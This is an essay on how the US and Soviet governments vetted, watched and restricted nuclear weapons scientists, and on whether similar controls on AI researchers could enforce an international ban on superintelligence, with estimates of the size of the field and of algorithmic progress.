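# Surveillance, clearances and travel controls on nuclear weapons scientists, and whether AI researchers could be controlled the same way

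## Why governments controlled weapons scientists as well as weapons

Between 1942 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and both closely controlled the people who knew how to design them. They investigated scientists before giving them access to secrets, put many of them to work at fenced sites, watched some of them at home, and had a say in whether they could go abroad. The two countries were in an arms race, so each government wanted its own scientists to work as fast as possible and didn't want anyone else to learn from them.

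Controls on scientists matter again because some researchers and campaigners want an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a ban would start with computer chips, which are expensive and fairly easy to trace. It would probably also have to limit what machine-learning researchers may work on, and somebody would have to check that they complied. The nuclear programmes are the obvious precedent, though they are misleading in some respects.

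### What a weapons scientist knows

A government that holds all the plutonium and locks up all the blueprints still has reason to worry about its physicists, because some of what they know isn't in the blueprints. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) explains this by separating explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, in the two sociologists' definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is whatever people can put into words or symbols and therefore store, copy and send. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be. People pick it up by working next to someone who has it, or by trial and error. In a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi used the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but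 few could explain, and which no parent teaches from a list of instructions.

The Soviet Union had a description and detailed diagram of the first American plutonium bomb, but it still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the material to Soviet intelligence in June 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received it later that year. His team was already working on its own design but decided that a copy would be safer. Stalin gave the work enormous priority, but Soviet engineers had to find out for themselves how to cast large blocks of high explosive of even quality, how to make the charges detonate uniformly, and how to build the electrical system that fired them together. According to Khariton, his people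 had to redo all the same calculations and experiments.

More than twenty Britons had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped to write a working manual from memory. Britain still took five years to build its bomb, longer than the Soviet Union, which had no such veterans. This counts a little against the view that veterans are decisive. None of the British veterans knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium, and the team filled gaps in the explosive with PVC tape. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute part of the British delay to a shortage of resources and to other state bodies that would not release skilled staff. They also point out that no British scientist had taken part in every aspect of the work at Los Alamos.

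Their other evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out major pieces of physics, and that experienced people had to judge which results to trust. One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and failed. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful. In the late 1980s, by one designer's count, the United States had about fifty good designers.

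Some of these people had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, because a ban on nuclear testing threatened their work. The paper acknowledges this, but replies that laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. The historical evidence is a bigger problem, because the four years the Soviet Union took to build a bomb include building an entire industry to produce plutonium, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. The first test by each new nuclear state also seems to have worked. Lack of tacit knowledge therefore probably added years to newcomers' work but did not stop them. A few years matter a great deal in an arms race, which is reason enough for a government to guard its designers.

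The "uninvention" in the paper's title is the bolder idea that if design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill would die with the people who had it. A later government would then have to reinvent the bomb, even with the old diagrams. MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify this heavily. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, which alone would prevent a great deal of doubt and wasted effort. Civilian reactors and conventional explosives work would preserve related skills, and a crude bomb might need less skill than a modern one. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

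### Five instruments and who ran them

Both states chose whom to control, cleared those people for secret work, isolated their workplaces, kept them under surveillance, and limited their travel and later employment. The agencies often changed names, but their division of labour stayed fairly stable.

The US Army, whose Manhattan Engineer District ran the American bomb project from 1942, was the first to choose whom to control. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over in 1947, and the Department of Energy inherited the weapons laboratories in 1977 after a short-lived agency in between. Congress set the boundary of the controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created Restricted Data, a category of nuclear weapons information that is secret from the moment it exists unless the government releases it. Anyone who needed such information for a job came under the controls.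 In the Soviet Union, a Special Committee under Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's security chief, took charge in August 1945, and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the programme from 1953. MacKenzie reports that when Khariton named 70 people he wanted for the first Soviet design centre, he had to explain why he needed so many, though he turned out to need many times that number.

A security clearance is an official decision, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information. U.S. Army officers handled clearances during the war. From 1947 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigated applicants, and the Atomic Energy Commission granted or refused the Q clearance, which covered nuclear weapons information. In 1952 Congress moved most of the routine investigations to the Civil Service Commission. In the Soviet Union, the secret police, which became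 the KGB in 1954, vetted candidates. Inside each institute, a security office called the First Department kept the secret papers and controlled which staff could see them.

The Army built Los Alamos in New Mexico and large production sites in Tennessee and Washington State to isolate the work. It also imposed compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information their task required. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission owned the sites and contractors operated them; the University of California ran Los Alamos. The Soviet programme built closed cities, which people needed official permission to enter, leave or live in.

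Surveillance of cleared staff is part of counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping spies and leaks. Army intelligence officers carried it out during the Manhattan Project, and the FBI took the lead afterwards alongside the Commission's security staff. In the Soviet Union, the secret police checked scientists before they were hired and watched them for the rest of their careers, using officers and informants inside the institutes.

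The United States and the Soviet Union differed most in how they controlled travel and later employment. The State Department could refuse an American a passport, though the courts began to narrow that power in 1958, and cleared employees had to follow their agency's rules on foreign trips. Someone who left the laboratories could take almost any job but had to keep Restricted Data secret for life. A Soviet citizen needed the state's permission for any trip abroad, and past access to secrets was a standard ground for refusal. The Soviet state was also nearly the only employer, so it had little need for separate rules about a scientist's next job.

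### Guarding a secret and preventing research

Governments imposed these controls on research they wanted done. The controls were conditions of a job that gave scientists access to equipment that existed nowhere else. A designer who lost clearance could no longer work on weapons, because the state owned the laboratories, the plutonium and the test sites. Security officers feared that someone with authorized access would leak, steal or misuse information.

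A ban on superintelligence would have to stop research whose basic methods are already public. Students learn them from textbooks, companies and universities have published thousands of papers, and anyone can download capable models. Keeping new results secret would not change that. The ban would have to prohibit the work itself, even if no one published it, and a government that joined would have to apply the ban to its own laboratories as well as to its rivals. A secrecy system that delayed a rival by four years had achieved something valuable, but under a ban, a delay of that length would help only if someone used the time.

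Governments did try to prevent nuclear research in other countries, which is closer to what a ban on superintelligence would require. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, five states besides the United States had set off nuclear explosions by the mid-1990s, despite efforts to keep weapons staff from moving between national programmes. The most prominent barrier to the spread of the bomb had been control over plutonium and enriched uranium. By that precedent, a ban on superintelligence should focus on chips and leave researchers mostly alone.

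### Why a limit on computing leads back to people

Controlling chips is less dependable than controlling plutonium because the computing power needed for a given AI capability may fall by roughly two-thirds every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. The fall comes from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let the same computing power produce a more capable system.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs, and leave runs below 10^22 unmonitored. Suppose that each year a developer needs only a third of the previous year's computing to reach the same capability. After one year, a run at the 10^24 limit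 could match one that originally needed 3 times as much computing. After five years, it could match one that originally needed 3^5, or 243, times as much.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 operations. Dividing 10^26 by 243 gives about 4 × 10^23, which is well under the limit. Five years into the agreement, a developer could therefore lawfully train the equal of a model that needed a hundred times the permitted computing when the parties signed. To keep the limit as strict as it was on the first day, the parties would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^21, which is within the range the draft leaves unmonitored.

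The figure of 3 is a 2024 estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied more than 200 language-model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

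Later estimates vary much more widely. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, collects estimates from 3 to 60. Direct comparisons of individual models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) range from 2 to 400, with a median around 10, but they rest on few data points and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. At the low end, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a central rate of about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He focuses mainly on the computing needed to run a model rather than to train one.

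The table converts these rates into five-year factors and shows how long it would take for a run within a 10^24 limit to match a 10^26 run.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Factor after five years | Years until a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 | 180 | 4.4 |
| Worked example | 3 | 243 | 4.2 |
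| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6 | 7,800 | 2.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| Barnett, high end | 60 | 780 million | 1.1 |

The disagreement matters less for a ban that might have to last decades, because even the slowest rate in the table uses up the hundredfold margin in about eleven years.

A better objection is that nobody should project these rates forward under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains depend heavily on scale. At a performance level typical of very small models, all the innovations tested gave a combined improvement of only about 7.9 times over an older type of network. At 2023 levels of computing, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If progress comes in rare jumps that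 help mainly in large training runs, then a limit on large runs would also hold back some of the progress that makes the limit less effective. The five-year factor of 243 is best read as what could happen if research went on as before.

Whether AI progress continues as before depends on researchers, which is why advocates of a ban also consider controls on people. Barnett, who wrote the draft agreement with three others, expects that governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months. He suggests that they could enforce these restrictions by keeping track of researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. He thinks it helps that relatively few people can push the frontier forward, because a secret programme that recruited them would be hard to hide. He acknowledges that the scheme would work less well if researchers moved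 to countries that refuse to cooperate.

Tadepalli was studying a different question, but his estimates give some idea of how much research effort matters. His central estimate is that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient with each doubling of cumulative research effort. If that holds, freezing research effort would considerably slow the efficiency gains that weaken a limit on computing. However, his uncertainty is large, and he infers the relationship from years when staff numbers and efficiency both grew quickly, so it may not hold if research is cut back. Barnett also warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can automate AI research.

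## Deciding who should be controlled

Before a government can vet researchers or stop them from travelling, it has to decide whom the rules cover. A narrow rule leaves out people who could do the forbidden work, and a broad one burdens many who never would. In the nuclear programmes, people mostly came under control when they took a job at a weapons laboratory or factory, and the security office had their names. Even so, estimates of how many Soviet staff could design a bomb range from about a hundred to three thousand. The estimates for AI are rougher, and no single employer has a list.

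### How many people the nuclear programmes controlled

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took that figure from a once-secret personnel report and calls it misleading because workers constantly came and went. Construction crews at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, lost a fifth of their workers a month on average. The project had hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them joined in time to help make the wartime bombs. Both totals are approximate, because he read the larger one off a graph and calculated the smaller one by assuming a turnover of about 17% a month. Someone who took two jobs on the project may also be counted twice.

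Very few of these people knew how the bomb worked. Most did not know that they were helping to build one, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* The staff of Los Alamos is the nearest thing to a count of those who understood the bomb. Wellerstein puts it at a couple of thousand at most, under 2% of the peak workforce. That figure includes many people who were not designers, but it probably leaves out soldiers who worked at the laboratory, because his graph covers contractors' employees.

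Western governments made similar estimates for the Soviet Union around 1992, when they feared that badly paid weapons staff would sell their skills abroad. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (1995), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reprints a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimate that some 900,000 people, including soldiers, had clearances to work with nuclear weapons. The CIA thought that about 2,000 of them knew weapon design in detail and 3,000 to 5,000 were highly skilled in producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Robert Gates, the CIA's director, told the Senate in January 1992 that nearly a million people worked on producing the weapons and one or two thousand could design them, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*.

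Other officials counted differently. The British minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that 10,000 to 15,000 scientists had some knowledge of weapons production, and that 2,000 to 3,000 of them had access to the most sensitive information (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 November 1992*). Robert Gallucci, a senior official at the US State Department, sorted people by what they could do. He thought that only 100 to 200 could direct a whole weapons programme, according to remarks quoted by SIPRI. By his count, some thousands could design or make part of a weapon, tens of thousands worked on plutonium and uranium, and support staff brought the total to nearly 100,000.

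These estimates differ mainly because they count different things. The number of people with a clearance is nearly 900,000 higher than the number who could run a bomb programme, and an official who wants money for a problem can choose whichever number suits. Job titles don't help much either. The Russian ministry that inherited the Soviet nuclear complex had over a million employees, and it said 16.5% of them worked in science. That is at least 165,000 people, about eighty times the CIA's count of those with detailed design knowledge, though the ministry also ran civilian nuclear power.

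By the CIA's figures, the Soviet state had cleared about 450 people for each one who knew weapon design in detail. This was reasonable for protecting secrets, since a typist can pass on a document without understanding it. A ban on research only needs to control the people who can do the research, so in principle it could ignore most of the others with access.

### How many AI researchers there are

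Scher and colleagues estimated the size of the AI field in notes to their draft agreement of November 2025, starting with the number of people credited on major models. OpenAI credited 470 contributors when it announced GPT-5, Google listed 1,135 in its report on Gemini 1.5, and Meta named 559 authors on its Llama 3 paper. Three Chinese developers named 199 people for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2, bringing the total to 2,708. Anthropic, xAI and other companies don't give enough detail to count, so Scher and colleagues put the total at about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies.

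Nearly half of the 5,000 is therefore a guess, though not a wild one. The six developers average about 450 names each, and the guess allows for five more developers of that size. The count has errors in both directions. The lists span about a year and a half, so anyone who moved from Meta to OpenAI in that time could be on both. They can also include managers, lawyers and people who label data. But each list covers only one model, so it misses colleagues who worked on something else, and the newest list dates from August 2025. The true number could easily be as low as 2,500 or as high as 10,000.

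Scher and colleagues think that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Their evidence is a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would give a very expensive supply of computing power to build a frontier model. This is one man's opinion about whom he would trust with an expensive project, which depends on track record as well as ability. The 2,708 includes nobody from Amazon. Luan's figure is close to Gallucci's 100 to 200, but that may only mean that experts tend to give numbers of this size when asked how many people could run the whole project.

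The wider estimates are less well supported. Scher and colleagues put attendance at top AI conferences at about 70,000 but give no source. If that figure is the sum of attendance at each conference, it counts many researchers more than once, because they go to several a year.

For hardware, they added up the employees of ten companies, including the chip manufacturer TSMC and Huawei, and rounded the total from 896,000 to a million. More than half of those people work for Samsung or Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. They acknowledge that there may be only a few thousand crucial hardware researchers.

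The broadest group they count is people with basic technical knowledge of AI, who number in the millions or tens of millions. They cite the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course. These two groups must overlap, and opening an account is very weak evidence of technical skill.

The table compares the AI and Soviet estimates. The rows match only loosely because a clearance, unlike "basic knowledge", is a legal status.

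| Group | Soviet nuclear weapons, about 1992 | AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Could lead a whole project | 100–200 (Gallucci) | Under 150 (Luan) |
| Detailed design knowledge, or a technical job at a leading developer | 1,000–3,000 (Gates, CIA, Hamilton) | About 5,000 |
| Some specialist knowledge | 10,000–15,000 (Hamilton) | About 70,000 |
| Widest group | 900,000 with clearances (CIA) | Several million to tens of millions |

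The upper rows suggest that the core of the AI field is not much larger than the core of the Soviet weapons programme. The difference in size is in the lower rows. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter, which is well above the number who work at the leading companies.

### Employers, countries and passports

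Of the 2,708 names, 2,164 (about 80%) come from American companies and 544 from Chinese ones. Adding Anthropic and xAI would raise the American share, and adding more Chinese developers would lower it. On these figures, the United States and China could reach most leading developers through their head offices, which is one reason the draft agreement puts those two governments in charge.

A government that wants to control AI researchers has to decide whether to cover people who work for its companies, people who live on its territory, or its own citizens wherever they are. Each choice would cover a different set of people. For a Soviet weapons designer, the employer, country of residence and country of citizenship were all the same state. An AI researcher may live outside the country where the employer has its head office, or hold another country's passport. Google runs much of its AI research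 from London, and the big American companies recruit from all over the world. Contributor lists don't give people's citizenship or where they studied. A Chinese citizen who works in London for an American company might have to follow three sets of rules, or none if each government left the matter to the others.

### Skills and experiments outside the leading companies

Nuclear weapon design skills have almost no civilian use. *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1994) raised the concern that designers might therefore sell their skills to a foreign weapons programme. It considered chemical and biological weapons scientists a lesser concern because their skills had more obvious civilian uses. But specialisation also made nuclear designers easy to identify, since hardly anyone learned the work outside a state laboratory.

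AI researchers are more like the chemists and biologists. Much of the work of training a language model is ordinary software engineering, and people who build search engines or translation tools use many of the same methods. Meta and DeepSeek have also published extensive details of how they trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, so a capable engineer can learn a great deal without working for either company.

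That engineer may not need much hardware either. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining, the long first stage in which those models learned from a huge quantity of text. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, he worked out how many operations the experiments had used and how fast the hardware was. Researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, or the equivalent in other chips. They could also have developed about half under a cap on total operations set at the amount OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2.

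The transformer shows how little computing power such work can require. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Barnett estimates that the experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 running at half its theoretical speed could perform in less than a day.

The draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so eight would have cost roughly $250,000, which a small company or a university department can afford. Scher regards clusters of this size as effectively undetectable. A register of chip owners would not reveal who was doing this kind of research.

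"Half" is a rough estimate. Barnett could count only published experiments, and failed attempts may have used far more computing. He left out closed models and everything that companies do after pretraining. Some of the original papers never tested their ideas at large scale. According to Scher, industry practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in large ones. Someone with eight chips could therefore invent a method without being able to tell whether it would improve a frontier model. But the study may also understate what small groups could do, because researchers with few chips could run them for longer and design experiments that need less computing.

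More importantly, the hardware used to develop new innovations grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, far more than anyone could keep unmonitored under the draft. Researchers would then depend on large facilities again, somewhat as weapons designers did, and a government could find most of them by checking who used the machines. But Barnett warns that a shortage of hardware might lead people to pursue innovations that need less of it. His figure of one half is reasonable for methods invented up to 2024 but probably too high for the newest ones.

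### Three possible perimeters

The smallest plausible group to control is the 5,000 or so technical staff of the leading companies. A government could compile a list of them from payrolls in a few weeks. The list would cover most people with recent experience of very large training runs, who are the people a secret state project would most want to recruit.

The list would miss everyone who had already left the leading companies. If 15% of their staff left each year and were replaced, after five years there would be 3,750 former employees who knew much of what the current ones know. The list would also miss universities and smaller companies, where much of the inventing happens. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and he suspects that even this overstates its share, because companies tend to cite their own work. The list would leave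 out chip designers too, although the draft agreement would restrict some of their research.

A perimeter of 70,000, based on conference attendance, would cover many of the academics and students, but also people who use AI to read medical scans or steer robots, whose work the draft explicitly permits. It would miss engineers who keep large training runs going but never attend a conference, and staff whose employers no longer let them publish. The biggest problem is that attendance is voluntary, and people would stop registering once doing so led to interviews and travel checks. A government could use old attendance lists once, but it would need another way to find newcomers.

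A list of several million people would include most of those who could make a small contribution. It would also be several times the size of the cleared Soviet workforce, and individual background checks would be too expensive for most of the people on it. It would still miss some people. The draft agreement leaves room to restrict other approaches to AI, such as those inspired by the brain, and a neuroscientist who pursued one might never have opened a Hugging Face account. The list would also leave out AI systems, which Scher expects to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

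A list of several million people is little different from a law that applies to everyone, and the draft agreement comes close to this. It would prohibit certain research for the whole population and limit interviews and employment checks to a smaller group. Scher and colleagues define this group by people's work, and it would include researchers who had worked on restricted topics before and those now working in adjacent areas. That definition would include former employees whom a payroll list misses and exclude many of the people at a conference. But someone would have to decide which areas count as adjacent, and because so many methods are shared across the field, the group could range from a few thousand people to most of the 70,000.

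The risk from people who escape individual checks depends on how many of them would break the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If 5,000 people had been doing the research, the remaining effort would be the equivalent of 50 to 500 people's work. That is roughly the number of people Luan would trust to build a frontier model, but these people would be scattered and in hiding, and few would have access to a large cluster of chips without a government's help.

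## Security clearances: vetting people before giving them access

Once a government has a list of people to control, it has to decide which of them to trust. A full background investigation for an American clearance costs a little under $6,000, so a government could easily afford one for every researcher at the leading AI companies. Citizenship would be a bigger obstacle, because the United States reserves full clearances for its citizens and many AI researchers there come from abroad. Investigators are used to looking for people who might leak a secret, but under a ban they would have to find people who might continue forbidden research.

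### How the Department of Energy clears someone today

A physicist can get a Q clearance only if a laboratory or contractor requests one for a job that involves nuclear weapons information. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about homes and jobs over the past ten years, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests and drug use. Lying on the form is a federal crime. The government has used much the same forms for over thirty years, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee federal vetting. In April 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, began testing a simpler replacement. Investigators send back about 3% of cases for faults such as missing fingerprints, which take an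 average of 12.5 days to fix.

Investigators check an applicant's answers against police, court, credit and employment records. They may then interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives, according to a former intelligence official writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. The CIA also gives its applicants a polygraph test. The official's own clearance took about six months. Many federal employees start work before the investigation ends, after a quick check of the most useful records, but they don't necessarily see secrets in the meantime.

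A Department of Energy security official decides the case by comparing the investigators' report with thirteen national guidelines. These include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, money problems, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Each guideline lists reasons for concern and facts that may outweigh them. If an applicant's parents live in China, for example, the official asks whether the Chinese government could use them to put pressure on the applicant, and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. Under the department's regulation, 10 CFR 710, the official must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

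The same regulation governs appeals. If the department has doubts that it can't settle, it must give its reasons in a letter, and the applicant has 20 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The applicant may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's, and the losing side can go to an appeal panel. Courts have mostly declined to review the merits of a refusal since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance.

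Until recently, investigators repeated much of this work every few years. DCSA stopped taking nearly all orders for these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers search official records and flag new arrests or debts. Investigators review these alerts, and the number waiting for review rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the spring of 2026, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

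People with the most dangerous jobs, such as those who handle nuclear explosives or large amounts of plutonium, must also join the Human Reliability Program under 10 CFR 712. They see a doctor and a psychologist, their supervisors review them every year, and they take random drug and alcohol tests. A manager who is worried about someone can remove them from the work immediately, without proof of wrongdoing. The programme is meant to catch illness, exhaustion and distress as well as disloyalty.

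### From wartime checks to a legal test

Clearances for nuclear research are older than the Manhattan Project. In June 1940 the government's uranium committee came under military-style security rules that required every employee to have a clearance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. After the Army took over in 1942, it had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly, and most got only a routine check. Army investigators looked harder at anyone whose file was thin or worrying, typically scientists who had recently come from abroad, especially from Axis-controlled countries.

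The Army was short of trained scientists, so it weighed the risk each person posed against what they could contribute. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later wrote that every security decision came second to finishing the bomb quickly. He also accepted Britain's assurances about its own team, which included the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs.

Congress replaced Groves's judgement with a legal test in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Before anyone could see Restricted Data, the FBI had to report on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Atomic Energy Commission had to find that access would not endanger national security. The test applied to contractors' staff as well as civil servants. The person's usefulness was not part of the test, although the commissioners could hardly ignore it.

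The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and kept the clearance test. A company that wanted a reactor licence had to promise not to let any employee see Restricted Data without a clearance. This is probably the best American precedent for vetting AI researchers, because it covered employees of private companies doing commercial work. But the rule depended on there being Restricted Data to protect, and the government has not classified AI companies' training methods, which are trade secrets.

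### The Oppenheimer case

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance when Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos in February 1943, and Groves knew the reasons. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-backed causes in the 1930s and kept donating to Spanish war relief through party channels until the spring of 1942. His wife, brother and sister-in-law had been Communists. The National Counterintelligence Center accepts that he never joined the party, though some historians disagree.

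Within months the Army was investigating Soviet espionage at the Berkeley laboratory where Oppenheimer had worked, and some of the suspects were people he knew. Boris Pash, the officer in charge, reported on 29 June that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Pash suggested that Groves could replace Oppenheimer, train a deputy who might replace him, or bring him to Washington and warn him that the government knew about his past. Pash recommended the warning. He thought Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his reputation and the honour that success would bring. He also wanted to assign Oppenheimer two bodyguards, who would be counterintelligence agents and would watch him.

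In July Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer without delay, whatever they knew about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves admitted four years later that no agency responsible only for security would have agreed to clear him. He had studied the file and concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal.

That August Oppenheimer told Pash that an intermediary had been trying to get information from Berkeley scientists for the Soviet Union, but he refused to name the man. Only when Groves ordered him to did he name Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature. Chevalier had in fact approached Oppenheimer himself, and Oppenheimer had turned him down. Oppenheimer later admitted that he had invented parts of the story he told Pash.

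The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed all this in 1947 and let Oppenheimer keep his clearance. He chaired its main scientific advisory committee, which in 1949 advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide who strongly supported the hydrogen bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets, and in December the Commission suspended his clearance. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, Groves's wartime deputy, sent him a letter with 24 allegations. Nearly all of them concerned his Communist associations and the Chevalier affair, but the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

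Oppenheimer asked for a hearing, and a three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The board had read his FBI file, but his lawyers couldn't see it. The FBI had also been listening to his conversations with them, and passed what it learned to Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, who wanted Oppenheimer removed. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the 1954 rules.

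The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. Gordon Gray, a university president, and Thomas Morgan, a businessman, agreed that he was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets. They refused him a clearance because they thought he had shown serious disregard for security rules, was too easily influenced, and had not been candid with the board. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, because his lack of enthusiasm had discouraged other scientists from joining the work. Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented. He pointed out that the Commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 on mostly the same facts, and argued that by 1954 he had become less of a risk.

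On 29 June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to uphold the denial of Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority cited his associations and what they called defects in his character, and insisted that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb. His consulting contract and clearance were due to expire the next day, so the decision protected very few secrets.

The security complaint against Oppenheimer was real. He had lied to counterintelligence officers about an espionage attempt, and he had kept seeing Chevalier, most recently in Paris in December 1953. Either would worry an official today. But the government had known most of this for years. The main changes since 1947 were the political climate and Oppenheimer's opposition to a weapon that powerful people wanted. In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the decision because the Commission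 had broken its own rules. She did not reconsider whether he deserved a clearance, but she concluded that the Commission's leaders had been more interested in discrediting him in the debate over nuclear policy than in protecting secrets.

The case shows how easily officials can move from asking whether a person is loyal to asking whether that person agrees with them. The written criteria did not prevent this, because "character" and "candour" are vague enough to cover a man whose advice was unwelcome. Officials vetting AI researchers would be more tempted to do the same. A government racing to build superintelligence might distrust researchers who wanted a ban, while one enforcing a ban would have a good reason to ask about opinions, since a researcher who thinks humanity ought to build superintelligence is more likely to break the law. Asking only about conduct, such as whether someone has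 hidden past work or lied about a computing cluster, would be safer, though it would miss people who have not yet done anything wrong.

### The Soviet questionnaire

Soviet citizens who did secret work needed one of three levels of access, called forms. The third form gave access to secret papers, the second to top-secret papers and the first to papers of "special importance". Applicants filled in a questionnaire and wrote a short autobiography for the First Department of their institute, which passed the file to the secret police. Those who were refused usually got no explanation and no hearing.

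The First Department also controlled everyday work. Scientists wrote their calculations in notebooks with numbered pages, which they handed in before they went home. A physicist who lost his access could be barred from reading his own reports.

Soviet officials cared a great deal about family. The questionnaire asked whether a person had relatives abroad, whether any relatives had criminal convictions, and whether they had lived under German occupation during the war. Its best-known question, the "fifth line", asked for nationality, which in Soviet usage meant ethnic origin. From the late 1940s, and again after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, many institutes limited the number of Jews in secret jobs, without any published rule.

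Like Groves, the Soviet leadership overlooked security concerns when it needed someone. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, was Jewish. His mother had emigrated, and his father had edited a Russian newspaper in Latvia until the Soviet secret police arrested him in 1940. On paper, this background made Khariton highly unsuitable. Lev Altshuler, an explosives specialist at the same design centre, told a visiting commission around 1950 that he disagreed with the party's line on genetics, and the commission wanted to remove him. By Altshuler's account, Khariton telephoned Beria, who asked only whether Khariton really needed him and then let him stay.

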